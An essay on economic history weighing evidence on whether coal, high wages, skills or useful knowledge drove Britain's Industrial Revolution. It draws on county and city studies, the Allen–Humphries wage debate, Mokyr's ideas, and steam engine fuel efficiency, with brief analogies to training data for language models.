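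One worry is reverse causation. Cotton mills were already hiring in the 1790s, so a blacksmith's apprentice in a mill town could have become a mechanic because of the mills. Alexandra de Pleijt, Alessandro Nuvolari and Jacob Weisdorf have in fact linked the growth of skilled labour to the spread of steam engines.

Kelly and colleagues dealt with this by using the fees for becoming a watchmaker's apprentice between 1750 and 1780, when there were still few mills. They reasoned that fees would be lower where many skilled masters competed for boys. Fees did predict how many mechanics a county had a generation later. When the researchers estimated the effect of skill on textiles using only the variation in skill that fees predicted, the estimate was somewhat larger than before but much less precise.

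The method is clever, but the fee data have a serious gap because they come from the records of the London watchmakers' guild. About half of English watchmakers never served an apprenticeship through the guild, and in Lancashire, the centre of both watchmaking and cotton, about 80% never did. Reassuringly, skill did not predict where people worked in old trades such as shoemaking and carpentry, so the measure doesn't simply pick out counties with many craftsmen.

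### Why both findings can be right

The two studies measure different things. County Durham had abundant coal and became a county of miners rather than weavers. It counts in favour of coal in a study of city growth but against it in a study of textile employment. Coal did matter for metals, as these estimates from Kelly and colleagues show:

| Outcome in an English county | Difference in a county twice as far from coal |
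|---|---|
| Share of men who were mechanics or toolmakers, trained around the 1790s | 21% to 25% smaller |
| Employment in metal manufacturing, 1851 | 34% smaller |
| Share of men in textiles, 1831, with equal skills and wages | 19% larger, but anything from 45% smaller to 2.6 times as large is possible |

The estimate in the last row is close enough to zero that coal may have had no direct effect on textiles, but with only 41 counties, it is too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

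The first row matters more. Coal supplied cheap heat for forges and furnaces, and over centuries the people who worked at them became skilled with metal. The Lancashire watch trade grew up around an outcrop of low-sulphur coal suited to melting brass. When Kelly and colleagues compare counties with equal skills, they leave out any help coal gave industry by creating those skills. Multiplying their estimates together suggests that this help was large. A county twice as far from coal would have had about 40% less textile employment purely because it had fewer mechanics. This calculation is rough, since counties near coal may also have had more mechanics for other reasons. But it fits their own account, in which coal was vital to early industry as a source of heat and skill, though not of power.

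The studies also cover different periods. The county study looks at textiles in 1831 and 1851, but much of the effect of coal on European cities appears only by 1900. Textile mills needed little coal at first because most ran on water power. In 1800, steam spun at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton and supplied about a fifth of Britain's installed horsepower. In 1870, it supplied 90% of that horsepower. By around 1880, the British cotton industry burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton.

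Finally, distance from the coalfields mattered less in England than in Europe as a whole. On the eve of the Industrial Revolution, boats could reach about 580 places in England and Wales, and coastal shipments of coal rose from 1.5 million tons in 1780 to 5.7 million in 1829. A mill far from the pits could therefore still get coal, while many towns in inland Spain could not. But cheap transport is only part of the explanation, since O'Rourke and Fernihough found that coal in British and Irish counties in the 1840s was clearly more expensive farther from the coalfields. The higher price probably mattered little to a mill that spent a small part of its budget on fuel, but a great deal to an ironworks.

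### What a comparison of places leaves out

These studies are good evidence of where industry went once the machines existed, but much weaker evidence of how much industry there would have been in total. In the example of the two towns, both might have grown to 50,000 without coal, and coal might only have drawn 10,000 people from one to the other. The estimated effect of coal would still be a factor of 1.5, even though the total population had not changed.

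Clark and Jacks estimated that England would have lost about 4% of its GDP if all its coal had been overseas. O'Rourke and Fernihough's results don't refute this estimate, because a small saving can decide where a factory is built. If production costs 4% less on a coalfield, most owners may build there and the surrounding towns will boom, but without the coalfield the same owners might have built elsewhere and paid the extra 4%.

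The method can also understate coal's importance. Railways burned coal and carried cheap goods to cities far from any mine. The year effect absorbs any benefits that reached every city equally, so the method can't separate them from the effects of better food or fewer epidemics. So it can't show whether Europe would have industrialised without coal, because every part of Europe had access to coal or to things made with it.

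O'Rourke and Fernihough also don't separate coal from the inventions that used it. Coal lay in the same places in 1600 and 1900, but it helped cities grow only after people had coke furnaces and steam engines. They estimate the joint effect of having coal nearby and knowing how to use it, and they themselves call technological progress the underlying force. The county study is also limited, because it shows that mills went to counties with many mechanics, but not how many of the machines would have existed if England as a whole had had fewer mechanics.

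Researchers could apply the same design to language models by comparing languages. The web has a great deal of text in English and very little in most other languages, but the Transformer became available for all of them in 2017. If models then improved most in the languages with plenty of text, this would be good evidence that the amount of text determined where the Transformer helped most. But it wouldn't show how well models would now handle English without the Transformer, or whether researchers would have found a method that needs less text if every language had been short of it.

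## What comparisons between countries say about coal and invention

Studies of towns and counties show where industry settled, but not why it began in Britain. To answer that, historians compare Britain with countries that had similar fuel, wealth or knowledge but industrialised later, such as the Netherlands, France and China. Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017) note that scholars still disagree about whether coal was vital. There are few countries to compare, and they differ in many ways at once, so it is easier to show that one advantage was not enough than to identify which was decisive.

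### Wrigley and the limits of land

The historian Tony Wrigley asked why Britain's growth did not stop. As he explains in a VoxEU column, Adam Smith and David Ricardo expected it to, because nearly everything people made depended on land. Land supplied food, wool, timber, fodder for horses, and the wood that ironmakers turned into charcoal. Using more land for wool left less for wheat. Wrigley calls this an organic economy. Trade and better farming could make it richer, but each further gain required farming poorer soil or putting more work into good soil, so growth eventually slowed.

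Coal removed this limit. Plants store only a tiny fraction of each year's sunlight, whereas coal holds what forests stored over millions of years. Wrigley (2010), in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, converted coal output into the area of woodland that could supply the same heat every year without shrinking. His figures come to roughly one acre per ton. The last row of the table applies that rate to the 1850s:

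| Date | English coal output | Woodland needed | Share of England's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 2.2 million tons | 2 to 3 million acres | 6% to 9% |
| 1800 | 11.2 million tons | 11 million acres | 34% |
| 1850s | 51.7 million tons | about 52 million acres | about 160% |

By the 1850s, coal supplied 92% of all energy in England and Wales, counting food and fodder, and people used almost five times as much energy per head as in the 1560s.

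Coal also made transport easier to improve. A mine can produce tens of thousands of tons a year at one spot, so a single canal or railway to it may pay for itself. Trees grow over a wide area, so few country roads carried enough wood to justify the cost of improving them.

Warde (2024), in *The organic economy*, says that Britain had no timber famine and that people switched to coal because it was cheaper. Without coal, they would also have burned less fuel and imported more. The acreages in the table therefore measure how much land coal replaced, not how much output Britain would have lost.

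The Netherlands is a difficult case for Wrigley because the Dutch had plenty of peat but did not start an industrial revolution. In the 17th century, they burned about 13.6 gigajoules of it per person a year, while the English burned 7.5 gigajoules of coal. The Dutch used the heat to make bricks, beer, sugar and glass, much as the English did, and had higher average incomes until at least 1700.

Wrigley replies that Dutch peat output fell after the mid-17th century, while English coal use per head rose more than fivefold by 1800. But the historians Jan de Vries and Ad van der Woude, whose work he relies on, found that the Dutch still had large peat deposits and could easily import British coal. They blame high production costs and weak demand instead. Dutch drainage boards bought steam engines in the 1780s, but manufacturers rarely did. Ample fuel and well-developed markets were evidently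 not enough to start an industrial revolution. Wrigley could still be right that growth on the British scale would have stalled without coal.

### Pomeranz and the Yangzi delta

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that in 1750 England was not clearly ahead of the Yangzi delta, the rich region around present-day Shanghai. Both had active markets, productive farms and many families who made cloth at home, and both were running short of land. In his account, England escaped the land shortage because it had coal close to its cities and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas.

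Historians call the foreign land used to produce a country's imports "ghost acres". Pomeranz calculated that replacing Britain's American cotton with home-grown wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres. He compared this with Wrigley's estimate that British coal supplied as much energy around 1815 as about 15 million acres of woodland.

China also had a lot of coal, and its ironmakers had used it centuries earlier. Pomeranz replies that most of it lay in the north-west, far from the delta and expensive to move overland. Mines there also tended to be dry, and fire was a greater danger than flooding, so their owners had little use for a steam pump. The mines around Newcastle flooded, and they were close to a navigable river and the sea.

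The economist Deirdre McCloskey objects that coal could be shipped, so its location can't explain much. She credits a new respect for merchants and inventors instead. Clark and Jacks estimate that importing all its coal would have cost England only about 4% of GDP, which supports her view. But costlier coal could still have made early steam engines impractical, because fuel was a major expense for their owners, though a minor one for most textile mills. McCloskey's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that coal made Britain rich than against the claim that cheap coal helped people develop the steam engine.

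Pomeranz's starting point has held up less well. In 2018, Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li concluded that by 1750 the gap between China and the leading European economies was too large for the delta to have matched them. Pomeranz has since accepted that the delta probably fell behind between 1700 and 1750. Coal and American land may explain why the gap became so wide, but they are less convincing as the reason it opened. By 1830, Britain was also buying most of its cotton from the independent United States, so the ghost acres show the value of trade more clearly than the value of owning colonies. (The plantations themselves depended on colonisation and slavery.)

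### Allen and machines worth inventing

Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile for British inventors to develop machines that saved labour by using more fuel and capital. He traces the high wages to foreign trade and, in *Why Britain industrialised when others did not*, to captive colonial markets. According to his VoxEU column, potters also adapted to prices. English kilns were cheap to build and let much of their heat escape, whereas Chinese potters, who paid more for fuel, built costly kilns that passed the hot air through one chamber after another.

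Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, tested the idea on the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that James Hargreaves developed in the 1760s to spin many threads at once. The jenny used no coal, so this is a test of the part about wages. Allen assumed that a woman spun for 250 days a year at 40% of full time, which makes 100 full days, and that a jenny with 24 spindles tripled her hourly output. She could then do the same work in 33 days and save 67. Her rate of return r is the value that solves

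J = sum over 10 years of (w × 67 − m)/(1 + r)^t

where J is the price of the jenny, w is a full day's wage, m is yearly maintenance and t is the year. The calculation for the two countries is:

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Full day's wage | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Labour saved each year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Maintenance each year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
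| Net saving each year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Time to recover the price | 2.5 years | 8.75 years |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments returned about 15%, so the jenny was a good investment in England but a poor one in France. Allen estimated a return of −5.2% in India, though he had to guess some prices there. These estimates fit the pattern of adoption, since Britain had about 20,000 jennies in 1788, while France had only about 900 in 1790, almost all in factories with state support. French spinners knew about the jenny, because the government had obtained one in 1771 and promoted it.

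However, French wages alone do not produce this result. At Allen's exchange rate of two sous to the penny, a jenny cost two-thirds more in France than in England. With French wages but the English price, the return would have been about 22%, still well above 15%. This is consistent with his theory, which concerns wages relative to the cost of capital. But he had no price for a small jenny in either country and assumed it cost half as much as a large workshop model.

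In 2011, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese raised another objection, that a spinner who bought a jenny would more likely work the same hours and sell more yarn. On the figures above, she would gain 200 days' pay a year instead of saving 67, and the French return would rise to about 54%. Allen accepted that this was more realistic, but pointed out that more yarn also required more carding and reeling, which the jenny did not speed up. He estimated that cleaning, carding and reeling together took about as long as spinning by hand. Once he included them, the jenny again paid in England but not in France.

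The savings from using the jenny explain its spread better than they explain its invention. As Crafts (2010) explains, Allen expects people to pay for developing a machine only if it will be profitable to use and the market is large enough. Allen estimates that developing the jenny cost at most about £500. If each of Britain's 20,000 jennies saved 333 pence a year, together they saved about £28,000 a year. But its inventor, Hargreaves, could not enforce his patent, so most of this went to other people.

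### The dispute over wages

Allen's argument depends on what women earned by spinning. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected thousands of records of spinners' pay and output and found low pay and no rise in wages that could explain the spinning jenny. They also object that Allen based his full-time wage on a "sturdy", hardworking spinner when nobody knows how many women resembled her, and that he dropped an unusually high wage from his series when he replied to them.

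Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, answers that Humphries and Schneider's records mostly don't show how many hours the women worked. He put full-time pay at 8 pence a day in the mid-18th century and assumed that a typical spinner worked 40% of full time, which gives 3.2 pence a day. This is close to what Humphries and Schneider found for the years after 1730, so the two sides roughly agree on earnings and disagree about hours. The hours matter because if 3.2 pence was pay for a full day, the return on an English jenny in the calculation above falls from 38% to about 9%, and buying one no longer makes sense.

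Allen's best evidence on hours comes from cotton. In 1760, spinning a pound of a common yarn cost 9 pence. A United States government study from 1899 found that similar yarn took 1.15 days to spin by hand, so a spinner would have earned 7.8 pence for a full day. This supports his figure, though the study relied partly on retired workers' memories of old methods. He also divides the 9 pence by a female servant's daily pay and gets 1.09 days, but that calculation assumes a wage much like the one in dispute.

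Judy Stephenson challenged another part of the evidence, the high wages of London builders. She argued that the usual figures are what contractors charged their clients, and that workers received up to 30% less. Allen thinks the correction is at most 8% for craftsmen and 17% for labourers, and that many workers earned more through piece rates. Even a 30% cut would not close the gap with Asia. Allen estimates that a London labourer could buy about four times what was needed for bare subsistence, while labourers in Beijing and Delhi could buy little more than the minimum. The comparison with France is more sensitive to this correction.

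### Mokyr and useful knowledge

The economic historian Joel Mokyr starts from knowledge instead of prices. He distinguishes prescriptive knowledge (instructions for making something work) from propositional knowledge (an understanding of why it works). People with only the instructions improve a technique largely by luck, and may waste years on alchemy or perpetual motion. Mokyr argues that inventions before the Industrial Revolution brought little lasting growth because they rarely led to further inventions. From the 17th century, experiments and precise measurement brought the two kinds of knowledge together. Britain also had many artisans who could turn a design into a working machine, and a Parliament that made it harder for groups threatened by change to block it.

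Scientific knowledge spread across Europe but industry did not, which is the main difficulty with crediting science for industrialization. In the 1780s, the French government sponsored an ironworks in Burgundy with four coke furnaces, ample capital and experienced English engineers. According to Allen, it failed because coal was too expensive. He also points out that Hargreaves was illiterate and owed nothing to science. In Allen's view, Britain's skills came partly from high wages, which let parents pay for schooling and apprenticeships.

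Mokyr can reply that a few hired engineers are no substitute for thousands of local mechanics, and that the jenny was an unusually simple machine. Kelly and colleagues found that English industry grew where mechanical skills were plentiful, which supports him. His theory explains well why invention continued, but to explain why Britain was ahead of France, he has to rely more on artisans than on science.

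In 2025, Mokyr received half of the economics prize for having "identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025). Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a 1992 model of creative destruction, in which firms do research to gain a monopoly that lasts until a competitor invents something better. If an invention earns £100 a year, the interest rate is 5%, and there is a 20% chance each year that a better one replaces it, the invention is worth 100/(0.05 + 0.20), or £400. A permanent monopoly would be worth £2,000. Faster progress by competitors therefore reduces the reward for each invention.

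*From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Academy's popular account, edited by Kerstin Enflo and John Hassler, endorses Mokyr's view that Britain came first because of its artisans and engineers. It does not discuss coal, wages or colonies as causes. In awarding the prize, the Academy recognised useful knowledge as necessary for lasting growth, but coal could have been necessary too. Aghion and Howitt's model can't show whether it was, because the model includes neither land nor energy.

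### How the steam engine outgrew cheap coal

The history of the steam engine suggests how these explanations fit together. In Newcomen's engine, steam condensed beneath a piston, and the pressure of the atmosphere then pushed the piston down. Experimenters in Italy, Germany and France had worked out the principle in the 17th century, so the science was not unique to Britain. But according to Allen's VoxEU column, early engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, which means they turned only about 0.4% of the coal's energy into useful work. A coal mine could run such an engine on pieces of coal too small to sell.

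Engineers measured an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel of coal. A horsepower-hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds, and a Newcastle bushel weighed 84 pounds, so

pounds of coal per horsepower-hour = 84 × 1.98/(duty in millions)

An engine that John Smeaton built in the 1770s had a duty of 9.45 million, which gives 17.6 pounds. The table sets Allen's figures for the beginning and end of the period beside approximate values from engineers' tests:

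| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|
| Newcomen, early 18th century | 45 pounds |
| Typical Newcomen engine near Newcastle, 1769 | about 30 pounds |
| Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1770s | about 18 pounds |
| Watt's engine with a separate condenser, late 1770s | about 9 pounds |
| Good high-pressure pumping engine in Cornwall, around 1840 | about 3 pounds |
| Best engines, mid-19th century | 2 pounds |

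Engines in everyday use often burned more than this.

Suppose a 10-horsepower engine runs for 4,000 hours a year, and coal costs 5 shillings a ton at the mine and 20 shillings in a distant town. Newcomen's engine would burn about £200 worth of coal a year at the mine and £800 worth in the town. Watt's would burn about £160 worth in the town, less than Newcomen's would at the mine. An engine that needed only 2 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour would burn £36 worth in the town.

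Cheap coal kept the wasteful engine in use long enough for engineers to improve it. Smeaton learned what to change partly by testing engines already at work around Newcastle. Expensive coal then gave engineers a reason to make engines more efficient still. Many of Watt's early customers were Cornish mines that brought their coal by sea from Wales, and he and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged them a third of the value of the fuel they saved. Skill mattered as well, because Watt's engine needed a more accurate cylinder than earlier workshops could make, and the ironmaster John Wilkinson provided one with a new boring machine. From 1811, Cornish engineers published monthly reports on their engines' duty, and the average roughly tripled in about 30 years.

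These improvements eventually ended Britain's advantage. Allen argues that by the middle of the 19th century, the new machines used so little fuel and labour that they were profitable even in France, where energy was expensive, and in India, where wages were low.

This extends Lawrence's comparison of data-hungry learning methods with Newcomen's engine. Plentiful web text may have helped produce methods that need less data, and that could later be useful where data is scarce, by giving researchers working models to study and companies a reason to pay for improvements. The steam engine took more than a century to become useful where coal was scarce, and its engineers could measure their progress by weighing coal and water.
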